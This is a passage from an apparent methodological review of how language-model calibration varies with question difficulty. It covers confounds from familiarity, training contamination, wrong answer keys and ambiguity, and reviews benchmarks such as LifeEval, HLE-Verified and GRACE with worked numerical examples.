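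For their main result, Abdallah and colleagues sorted answers by the popularity of the option the model selected. Confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 across the groups, but accuracy fell from 0.45 in the low-popularity group to 0.03 in the high-popularity group. They interpret this as miscalibration linked to popularity.

The design of the trap produces much of this pattern by itself. Popularity is rescaled within each question so that the most popular option scores 1, and in the trap that option is always wrong. Suppose the wrong options score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the correct one scores 0.2, and a model guesses at random with 25 percent confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, since it is right a quarter of the time. But when its answers are grouped by the popularity of the selected option, its accuracy is 100 percent below 0.3 and zero above 0.7, while its confidence stays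 at 25 percent.

The same objection applies to two other results. The correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was −0.89 for one model in the trap, but it would also be strongly negative for the random guesser. Abdallah and colleagues report that in 99.8 percent of errors on questions the models could answer without seeing options, the models chose an option more popular than the correct answer. Every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the correct answer, so this figure should be 100 percent whether or not the models tend to choose popular options.

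Comparing whole versions of the benchmark is fairer, because they have the same questions and correct answers. The table averages the published results of all 22 models on MuSiQue, the set of 874 questions used for the headline figures.

| Wrong options | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 35.3% | 53.0% | +17.7 points |
| The three most popular | 36.9% | 54.3% | +17.4 points |
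| One very popular, two moderately popular | 32.5% | 53.7% | +21.2 points |
| All less popular than the truth | 36.5% | 52.3% | +15.8 points |

Making the wrong options as popular as possible left the gap almost unchanged. Over all four sets, average accuracy was 43.8 percent in the trap and 43.3 percent when the correct answer was the most popular option. Abdallah and colleagues accept that very famous options can be easy to rule out, but they point out that many questions answered wrongly in the trap were answered correctly with less popular options. On MuSiQue, this was true of 17.4 percent of all answers. But since accuracy was nearly equal in the two versions, about as many answers must have been right in the trap and wrong with less popular options.

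Two findings still give the idea some support. The version with a single very popular option raised the gap by 3.5 points. Some stronger models also lost accuracy in the trap, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1 to 58.7 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4 percent. Those models have no confidence scores, so we can't tell whether their calibration also got worse. The last row of the table is also a weak comparison, because most of the correct answers were obscure and the researchers used random options whenever they couldn't find three that were less popular than the correct one.

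### How familiarity can create or hide a decline

Familiarity could distort a study of difficulty even if its effect on calibration is modest. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.5 on questions with a popular wrong answer and no gap on others, and that popular wrong answers are more common among hard questions, as Ni and colleagues found on their hardest set.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
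| Share with a popular wrong answer | 10% | 60% |
| Gap on those questions | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Gap on the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Overall gap | +0.05 | +0.30 |

Here, popular wrong answers cause the overconfidence, and difficulty has no effect of its own. Among questions with a popular wrong answer, the model is no more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and the same is true among questions without one. The study will still report that overconfidence rises sixfold with difficulty, because hard questions more often have a popular wrong answer.

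Familiarity can also hide a decline in calibration. Suppose a model lowers its confidence when a subject is obscure, but not when a question about a well-known subject is hard.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Hard, familiar | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Hard, obscure | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A study whose hard questions all concern obscure facts covers only the first and last rows, so it finds perfect calibration in both and misses the 30-point decline on hard questions about familiar things.

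Models don't always lower their confidence enough on unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions rooted in many cultures and found that, for most models, only 20 to 50 percent of answers given with more than 90 percent confidence were correct. ECE ranged from 34.1 points for a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. These figures combine unfamiliarity with difficulty, so they don't show which of the two the models failed to adjust for. They are a good reason to measure the direction of the effect for each model instead of assuming it.

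### Questions seen in training

A question is most familiar to a model that has already read it with its answer, and it can then be easy for the model however hard people find it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched internet-scale text for exact matches and reports several ways such questions get into training text. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web, other quizzes reuse benchmark questions, and papers and blogs quote them as examples. Most of the questions it found appeared with their answers.

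Estimates of the number of affected questions are rough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU and found signs of exposure for 13.8 percent. The rate for philosophy was 66.7 percent, but the sample covered 57 subjects, so that is probably six questions out of nine. Even a little exposure may matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that adding one copy of a test set to the training text let models predict the test set better than the estimated limit for training without it.

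Suppose a study classifies 100 questions as hard because few students can answer them, and the focal model saw 40 of them in training. It is 95 percent confident and 95 percent accurate on those 40, but 80 percent confident and 50 percent accurate on the other 60. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 points across all 100 questions, but by 30 points on the hard questions that are new to it. If the study instead estimates difficulty from the answers of other models trained on the same web pages, the 40 questions will move to the easy stratum. An older focal model that never saw them may then look overconfident on "easy" questions.

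One test for exposure uses the model's confidence. In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) had a model reword every question in a benchmark, then measured whether the tested model was more confident in its answers to the original wording. To check the method, they trained two small models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions. The test detected exposure to those questions but not to a set the models hadn't trained on. It gives only one result for a whole benchmark, so researchers can't use it to decide which questions to remove. *MMBench-Live* (2026) uses the test result only to compare benchmarks, not as proof of exposure.

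Removing exposed questions can change a benchmark's difficulty. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulated benchmarks in which exposure depended on difficulty. When the exposed questions were the hard ones, dropping them left an easier set that no longer represented the benchmark. Researchers who drop questions from a calibration study should therefore check the difficulty of those that remain in each stratum.

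Michael and colleagues had this problem with their life-expectancy test, because official life tables are widely available online. They searched the reasoning in 8,261 responses for signs that a model knew the tables, and separately analysed calibration on the 4,188 responses that showed no such signs. This is a sensible check, but it misses any model that uses a memorised table without mentioning it.

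### Crossing and matching

The cleanest remedy is a crossed design, with easy and hard questions at each level of familiarity. The researcher sorts questions by a familiarity measure and by held-out difficulty, then compares hard with easy questions at the same level of familiarity. This comparison gives a difference of zero in the first example above and recovers the missing 30 points in the second. With 100 questions in each of four cells, each hard-easy difference has a standard error of about 0.06, the same as in a 200-question study that ignores familiarity. Averaging the two differences reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

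The cell for obscure but easy questions is hard to fill with recall questions, because people can rarely recall facts that are rarely written about. Llama got only 5 percent of facts right in Cheang and colleagues' least viewed group. Puzzles that supply their own facts avoid this problem. For example, a puzzle can give people's birth years indirectly and ask who is oldest, using famous or unknown names to vary familiarity and two or ten people to vary difficulty. All four cells then contain the same kind of task, although the results may not apply to recall.

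A researcher limited to existing questions can pair each hard question with an easy one of similar familiarity, or use regression with several predictors. Pairing discards hard questions that have no easy match, so the result applies only to the range of familiarity where the two groups overlap. Pairing also depends on how accurately familiarity is measured. If page views correlate at 0.7 with true familiarity within each group, pairing on page views leaves about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) of the original difference in familiarity between hard and easy questions. A decline that shrinks but remains after pairing may therefore still come from familiarity.

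Using new questions avoids testing a model on questions it saw in training. *ConfidenceBench* keeps its 200 questions private for this reason, which means outsiders can't check them individually. But a new question about Obama's birthplace still concerns facts that a model has read thousands of times, so new questions need familiarity measures as well. Questions about events after a model's training ended concern facts it hasn't read, so they belong in a separate stratum.

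### When adjusting removes the effect

Many facts are hard because they are obscure, so adjusting for familiarity removes part of their difficulty. Suppose a doctor asks a model about rare diseases, and the model is overconfident because its training data contains so little about them. A study that compares only diseases with equal coverage in that data may find no effect of difficulty, but the model would still be overconfident about the rare diseases.

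Users can judge from the unadjusted decline, from +0.05 to +0.30 in the first example, how far to discount the model's confidence on hard questions like those in the study. The adjusted decline of zero predicts what would happen if questions got harder without any change in familiarity. Someone extrapolating to unsolved problems also needs the adjusted figure, because a famous unsolved problem is very hard but not obscure, unlike most hard trivia. A study can report both figures with little extra work.

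The adjustment should not include the popularity of the answer the model gave, because that popularity depends on whether the model got the question right. Grouping questions by it can therefore create a spurious pattern, as it did for the random guesser in PopMCQ. It is still useful for describing errors, which is how Ni and colleagues used it. A researcher who suspects that popular wrong answers matter can list the likeliest ones before running the model being studied, for example from other models' mistakes, and group questions by the popularity of those answers.

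## Separating difficulty from ambiguity and faulty answer keys

Some questions look hard only because they are flawed. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as mistakes. If an ambiguous question splits answerers evenly between two readings and the key accepts only one, about half fail even if they all know the facts. Matching questions for familiarity doesn't remove this problem, because a flawed question can be about a famous subject.

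### Why faulty questions collect at the hard end

Let $\pi$ be the share of all questions that are faulty, $c$ the share of those faulty questions that a pool of models fails, and $f$ the share of all questions that the pool fails. The share of faulty questions among the failures is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f} .$$

If 5 percent of the answer keys are wrong, and the pool fails 90 percent of the questions with wrong keys and 10 percent of the others, it fails 14 percent of all questions. About 32 percent of those failures are on questions with wrong keys.

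Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1 percent of all images, 28 percent of those that one standard classifier missed, and 61 percent of those that all 66 classifiers missed. By the formula above, about 21 percent of the wrongly labelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones.

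Unclear questions are also more common among those that models all fail. Guo also used VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each, and called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19 percent of all questions and 66 percent of those that six models all failed.

These are image benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to text benchmarks. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve language models all got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No clinician re-checked the questions, so the 107 are only suspected errors.

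Careful review can keep wrong labels from building up among hard items. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier had misclassified, human reviewers selected the clear ones. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10 percent of the images clear enough to judge, about the same rate as in ImageNet, although 60 of the 200 images were too unclear.

### What wrong keys do to the calibration gap

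Consider a model that is 95 percent confident and truly 95 percent accurate on every question, easy or hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong keys | 1% | 15% |
| Measured accuracy | 94.05% | 80.75% |
| Measured gap | +0.01 | +0.14 |

Faulty answer keys cause the whole decline. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $k$ of the keys is wrong, the wrong keys account for $ak$ of the gap, assuming that the model's own mistakes never match a wrong key. Difficulty scores from held-out models don't help, because those models are also marked wrong on the questions with faulty keys.

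Wrong answer keys make models look more overconfident than they are, and the effect is larger for better models. If 15 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 40 percent of the time looks 6 points more overconfident than it is, and one that is right 95 percent of the time looks 14 points more overconfident. Calibration can therefore seem to get worse between an old model and a new one tested on the same faulty questions, even when it hasn't.

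### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the question or task itself aleatoric. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, and Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, both separate the two with the same formula. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

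$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how spread out the true answers are, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has one correct answer, the entropy is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

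One of Tomov and colleagues' questions asks for a component of the fire triangle. They put the true distribution at 35 percent heat, 36 percent fuel and 29 percent oxygen, which has an entropy of 1.1. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though its answers vary from one sample to the next.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information is available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when measured on one feature but may separate when a second is added. Similarly, someone who asks about "the president in 1963" can remove the uncertainty by adding a date. Tomov and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for uncertainty that no clarification can remove, whereas other researchers use it mainly for questions that clarification would settle. The two kinds also mix when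 a model doesn't know enough to notice that a question has a second reading.

### What confidence should be when a question has two readings

The question "What is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust?" can fairly be read as being about the continents, where the answer is granite, or the ocean floor, where the answer is mafic rock such as basalt. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right under either reading, but it can't tell which one the answer key's author meant and picks one.

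| What confidence refers to | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|
| Being right under the reading the model adopted | 90% |
| Matching a key that accepts one reading, each equally likely | 45% |
| Matching a key that accepts both readings | 90% |

When the answer key for an ambiguous question accepts only one reading, a model's chance of matching the key is generally the chance that its answer is right under the reading it chose, multiplied by the chance that the key's author chose the same reading. For example, if the model has a 90 percent chance of being right under its reading, and 70 percent of key authors would share that reading, its confidence that it will match the key should be 63 percent.

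A study makes a model look more overconfident than it is if the model reports its confidence that an answer is right under one reading of an ambiguous question, but the researchers score that number as confidence that the answer matches the key. This adds a gap of 45 points on each such question. If these questions make up 20 percent of the hard stratum and 2 percent of the easy one, they add 9 points to the hard gap and about 1 point to the easy gap. Correcting the key can cause the opposite error. A model that sensibly gave 45 percent, allowing for a key that accepts only one reading, will look badly underconfident once the key accepts both.

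Which meaning of confidence is appropriate depends on whether the model states how it read the question. Someone who asks about rock usually has one reading in mind, as the key's author did, so if the model replies only "basalt", the relevant figure is 45 percent. If it replies "basalt, on the ocean floor", the person asking can see whether it understood the question, and 90 percent is more useful. The prompt should therefore tell the model what its confidence refers to and whether it may state its reading.

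### What ambiguity does to confidence scores

Questions with several acceptable answers distort confidence in the opposite direction from questions with several possible readings. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one is too vague to answer without clarification.

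When several answers were acceptable, the measures showed more uncertainty even for correct replies, because models divide their probability among the alternatives. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers gives each a token probability of 50 percent, although both are right. On vague questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and appeared more certain than when they got ordinary questions wrong. A stratum with both kinds of question may have a small overall calibration gap because underconfidence on the first kind offsets overconfidence on the second.

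The measures also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.61 on single-answer questions and 0.26 on those with several acceptable answers. It scored 0.42 when single-answer and vague questions were mixed, but part of that drop came from the grading, which counted any direct answer to a vague question as wrong.

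An older study, *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), had more encouraging results. It tested models on 2,042 questions with more than one answer each, asking them to list the answers. Uncertainty measures generally worked less well than on single-answer questions, but the study found that the entropy of token probabilities and the agreement between samples still helped predict correctness.

Tomov and colleagues go further, proving that when a question may have several correct answers, no formula based only on the model's distribution can separate ambiguity from the model's own uncertainty. For example, a model may split its probability evenly between two answers because it has learned that both are correct, or because it hasn't learned which one is. They show that entropy indicates epistemic uncertainty only when a question has one correct answer. In that case, high entropy guarantees high epistemic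 uncertainty, because widely spread predictions leave little probability for the correct answer. Low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely, provided the model is accurate on average.

They tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with single answers, and on 468 questions adapted from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. They estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often Wikipedia supported each answer, then measured how often semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty. Chance is 0.5, and semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.52 to 0.59 on the MAQA questions and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA.

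The proof is convincing, but the test measures something other than calibration. Suppose a model asked to name one part of the fire triangle answers heat 98 percent of the time and each of the other two parts 1 percent of the time. It is always right, yet its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is 1.9 because its proportions differ from Wikipedia's. In a calibration study that accepts any correct answer, its high confidence would not count as an error. This difference in what counts as an error probably explains part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues.

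### Can ambiguity be measured automatically?

Two studies from 2026 tried to separate ambiguity from ignorance. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) took six uncertainty measures from five models and trained small networks to predict which answers were wrong. They then added information about whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows how well semantic entropy predicted Qwen3-14B's errors with separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, again on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

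| Information about ambiguity | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Ambiguity labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| Estimated probability of ambiguity | 0.513 | 0.759 |

Surprisingly, estimates of the labels worked better than the labels themselves. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability is more informative than a yes or no. But they estimated the probability from signals produced by the model, and those signals can also indicate errors directly. For another uncertainty measure on TriviaQA, the estimates raised the score from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels lowered it slightly to 0.196. The smaller gains from the labels are therefore better evidence about ambiguity.

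The TriviaQA ambiguity labels are doubtful. A language model assigned them and, judging by the published accuracies, marked nearly half the questions as ambiguous, although Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 percent. On AmbigQA, which has human labels, Qwen3-14B got 50 percent of ambiguous questions right and 55 percent of the others, even though any listed answer counted as correct. Accepting several answers therefore reduces the concentration of ambiguous questions among the hard ones but may not remove it.

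The other study, *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, September 2026), measured ambiguity without looking at answers. An earlier method, from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one, then measures ambiguity by how much the answers disagree. *From Answers to Interpretations* objects that these answers also reflect what the model knows. A model that knows only one fact about a subject may give it under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent wordings differently, which makes a question look ambiguous when it isn't.

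They kept the clarifications but left out the answers. A model groups clarifications that mean the same thing and can estimate how likely each reading is. The ambiguity score is the entropy over the readings. To test their objection, they gave the same questions and clarifications to larger and smaller answering models. On AmbigQA, the older method was up to 4.2 points worse at detecting ambiguous questions with the smaller model.

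The new method scored an average of 63.34 across three benchmarks at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 60.85 for the best answer-based method. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The new method also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. But most of the improvement came from requests for database queries and questions about images. On AmbigQA, the benchmark most like the questions in calibration studies, the best versions of the two approaches were practically tied, at 66.97 and 66.72. Methods with scores this low are useful for suggesting readings to a human annotator, but not for deciding which questions to drop.

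### How many benchmark questions are faulty

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. The changes in accuracy imply that the wording or the answer changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

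The table gives accuracy and calibration error before and after the revision, both in percentage points. The "revised" columns cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 48 | 56 → 49 | 19 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 → 43 | 45 → 36 | 14 → 52 | 63 → 28 |
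| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 → 47 | 40 → 32 | 20 → 50 | 59 → 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 → 39 | 55 → 46 | 14 → 48 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30 → 38 | 66 → 57 | 14 → 48 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 56 → 46 | 8 → 47 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 → 29 | 73 → 63 | 8 → 43 | 83 → 47 |

Calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the improvement came almost entirely from changes to the answer keys rather than changes in the models' confidence. But calibration errors of 32 to 63 points remain on the full set, which still includes the 689 uncertain questions.

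After revision, all the models except Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better on the revised questions than on the full set. This makes sense if many of the revised questions were never very hard, since a filter that keeps questions models fail will also keep easy questions with wrong keys. But the audit may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues could send a question back to experts when several strong models failed it, and models helped to propose repairs. A wrong key that matched the models' answers was less likely to be noticed, so the true improvement may be somewhat smaller.

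Other benchmarks have high error rates too. *SALUS* (2026) audited two sets of questions that models must turn into database queries. It estimated that 37 percent of the questions in BIRD had annotation errors, even after its makers had updated it, and 27 percent of those in Spider. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse that judged about 30 percent of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable because each audit defined errors differently.

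### How to audit the questions

The most reliable check is for at least two experts to answer each question independently, without seeing the key or any model's answer. Experts who see the key first are more likely to talk themselves into accepting it. If the experts agree with each other and with the key, the question can stay. Otherwise, a third expert decides whether the key is wrong, the question is unclear, or one of the experts made a mistake.

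Annotators should also write down every fair reading of a question before anyone decides which answers to accept. The researcher can then reword the question to leave only one reading, or accept the correct answer under each. Accepting several answers doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' third dataset, every model scored 100 percent on the questions for which the key accepted both "yes" and "no". Such questions can't be used to measure calibration, so it is better to drop them.

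Correcting an answer key means removing wrong answers as well as adding right ones. In Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard, another set of images that models had misclassified, adding correct labels while keeping the old ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only correct labels, and leaving out images that had none, raised it by just 1.0 point, because the model no longer got credit for matching wrong labels.

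If experts can't check every question, they can start with suspicious ones, such as those that strong models miss and weak models get right (negative discrimination). Questions on which models agree with one another but disagree with the key are also suspicious, although a shared misconception can produce the same pattern. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a sensible way to divide the work for a set of 4,917 items, with models picking out suspicious labels and experts making the decisions.

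Reviewing only the flagged questions leaves errors among the others. Land and Bikel found that 81 percent of the questions their detector flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Even at those rates, a detector that flagged 50 questions out of 1,000 would catch about 40 faulty ones and miss about 28. Researchers therefore need to check a random sample of unflagged questions to estimate how many faulty ones remain.

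For a calibration study, the audit must be equally thorough in every stratum. If 15 percent of the keys in a stratum are wrong, checking 100 random questions from it estimates that rate with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The researcher can then compute the calibration gap on the checked questions alone, or divide measured accuracy by the share of correct keys. In the first example, dividing 80.75 percent by 0.85 recovers the true accuracy of 95 percent. This shortcut assumes that wrong keys are equally common on questions the model answers correctly and on those it doesn't.

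Re-checking only the questions that models got wrong makes the models look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident and 60 percent accurate on 1,000 hard questions, and reviewers would call one question in five unclear whether or not the model answered it correctly. If they review only the 400 wrong answers, they remove 80 questions, and accuracy rises to 600 out of 920, or 65 percent. On 1,000 easy questions with 95 percent confidence and accuracy, they remove 10 questions, and accuracy rises to 96 percent. The model now appears underconfident by 5 points on the hard questions and 1 point on the easy ones. If it had been overconfident by 5 points on the hard questions, the review would have hidden almost all of that overconfidence.

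## Setting difficulty by changing the question

Most of the problems described so far come from comparing questions that can differ in more than difficulty. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by making one kind of question harder in known steps.

### Guessing when someone will die

Michael and colleagues designed their life-expectancy test, LifeEval, so that the same question becomes harder as the allowed error shrinks. They gave a model an American's sex and an age the person had reached. The model guessed the age at death and estimated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

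The true chances come from US Social Security Administration life tables, which give the probability $q_i$ that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,\qquad S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j),$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess can achieve.

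In one item, the model guesses the age at which a man who has reached 25 will die, and a guess within 5 years counts as right. The paper's sample reply is a guess of 78 with 35 percent confidence. This guess is right if he dies at an age from 73 to 83, so its chance of being right is the share of 25-year-old men who reach 73 minus the share who reach 84. If those shares were 67 and 36 percent, the chance would be 31 percent and the model would be overconfident by 4 percentage points. If the best possible guess had a 34 percent chance of being right, the difficulty would be 1 minus 0.34, or 0.66.

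Across the eleven models, mean confidence at the 1-year range was 34.2 percent, while the actual probability was 9.6 percent. At the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. From the 1-year to the 20-year range, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but mean confidence rose by only 46.

In the table, the slope is how much the calibration gap (confidence minus actual probability) rises per unit of difficulty. A slope near 0 means confidence fell about as fast as the chance of success, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The last column gives the share of responses in which an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found clear use of specific values from the life tables.

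| Model | Type | Confidence | Actual probability | Slope | Used the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57% | 54% | 0.05 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.09 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.19 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 50% | 54% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 64% | 54% | 0.19 | 35% |
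| GPT-4o | Chat | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 64% | 53% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Chat | 72% | 54% | 0.87 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Chat | 60% | 48% | 0.94 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 80% | 53% | 1.00 | 0% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8 percent of the time on average, so nearly all the models guessed well. They differed mainly in their confidence. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models.

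It is less clear that reasoning caused this difference, because the labels may not describe how much each model reasoned in the experiment. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a chat model, got 97 percent right, matching the best reasoning models. The two Claude Sonnet models, labelled reasoning models, got 42 and 45 percent, not far above the other chat models. The four models that did well on the puzzles also used the life tables most often, so either reasoning or memorised figures could explain their low slopes. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Sonnet models had fairly low slopes with almost no sign of using the tables.

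### Which statistical artefacts remain

LifeEval avoids several problems with ordinary benchmarks. The life tables supply both difficulty and accuracy, so bad luck can't make a question look hard. The researchers didn't select for questions that models fail, although they dropped 57 of the 808 because at least one model gave no usable response. For a given age and sex, the topic is equally familiar at every range.

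The limits of the confidence scale can explain only a little of the result. Suppose a model's true confidence at the narrowest range is 10 percent and its reports are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The average report would reach 34 percent only if half the reports were 68 percent and the other half were zero.

Regression to the mean also remains. The correlation between confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. With a correlation of 0.48, confidence would have to vary about twice as much as actual probability to rise one-for-one with it on average, and a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't allow that much variation here. New answers would show the same pattern, so users still need to account for it.

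The life tables are also an imperfect answer key, because they apply the death rates of 2022 to a whole lifetime. A model that allows for future improvements in medicine may give a higher age and score lower as a result, although this matters little for people who are already old.

### Difficulty from chance alone

The difficulty in LifeEval comes from irreducible chance, since no amount of knowledge or reasoning would tell a model when a particular man will die. It is also obvious from the question, because a 1-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year range. When a question is hard because it requires long reasoning or knowledge the model lacks, the difficulty is often not apparent from the wording.

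The same study shows that a model can be well calibrated on one kind of difficulty but not on the other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of only 0.04 on LifeEval, but on the law school puzzles it was 81 percent confident and 42 percent accurate. There were only 86 puzzles, but a 39-point gap is well beyond what chance would explain.

*ConfidenceBench* found a different result for very hard questions. Fifty of its questions are about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident on these, whereas LifeEval's models were badly overconfident at the narrowest range. The format may explain part of the difference. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer can report 25 percent confidence, and many did so even though they guessed right more often than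 that. LifeEval's format has no such obvious default. *ConfidenceBench* also tested newer models.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world to generate outcomes, so models cannot answer from memorised tables. For example, a model reads a memo about a company and estimates the chance that it will default. The researchers know the correct answer, 12.3 percent in this case, because they wrote the rules that decide which companies default. They make the task harder in three steps by hiding more of the facts, and they give models example memos with outcomes to learn from.

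Their main score is the KL divergence between the true probability $p^*$ and the model's probability $q$,

$$p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q},$$

averaged over memos. It is zero only if the model gives the exact probability every time, so unlike the Brier score, it doesn't rise just because the outcome is uncertain. But it doesn't isolate calibration either. A model that ignores the memos and always gives the overall default rate is calibrated, yet its divergence is above zero. Hiding facts can only lower that model's divergence, because there is less to learn from each memo. A study of calibration by difficulty should instead use the exact probabilities to calculate the gap at each step.

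### Revealing clues one at a time

A question can also become easier as the answerer gets more information. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) uses the format of quizbowl, a team trivia game in which a moderator reads clues from hardest to easiest and players interrupt when they think they know the answer. One question, whose answer is Brooklyn, begins with a film studio in Midwood and ends with Coney Island. Expert writers produced 243 questions with 1,236 sentences of clues. In three live competitions with 93 matches, 17 human teams played against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model.

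The clues did make the questions easier. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9 percent after a fifth of each question to 54 percent at the end. To score calibration, Sung and colleagues first set $g_t$ to 1 if the model's guess after clue $t$ is right and −1 if it is wrong, and multiplied it by the model's confidence $c_t$. Their measure, CalScore, also gives more weight to clues that few human teams could answer from:

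$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr),$$

where $h_t$ is the share of human interruptions up to clue $t$ that were correct, and $r$ rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are meant to indicate better calibration. The table gives results for stated confidence.

| Model | ECE | Without human weighting | CalScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
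| GPT-4o | 0.224 | 0.601 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.392 | 0.685 | 0.719 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.570 | 0.739 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.881 |

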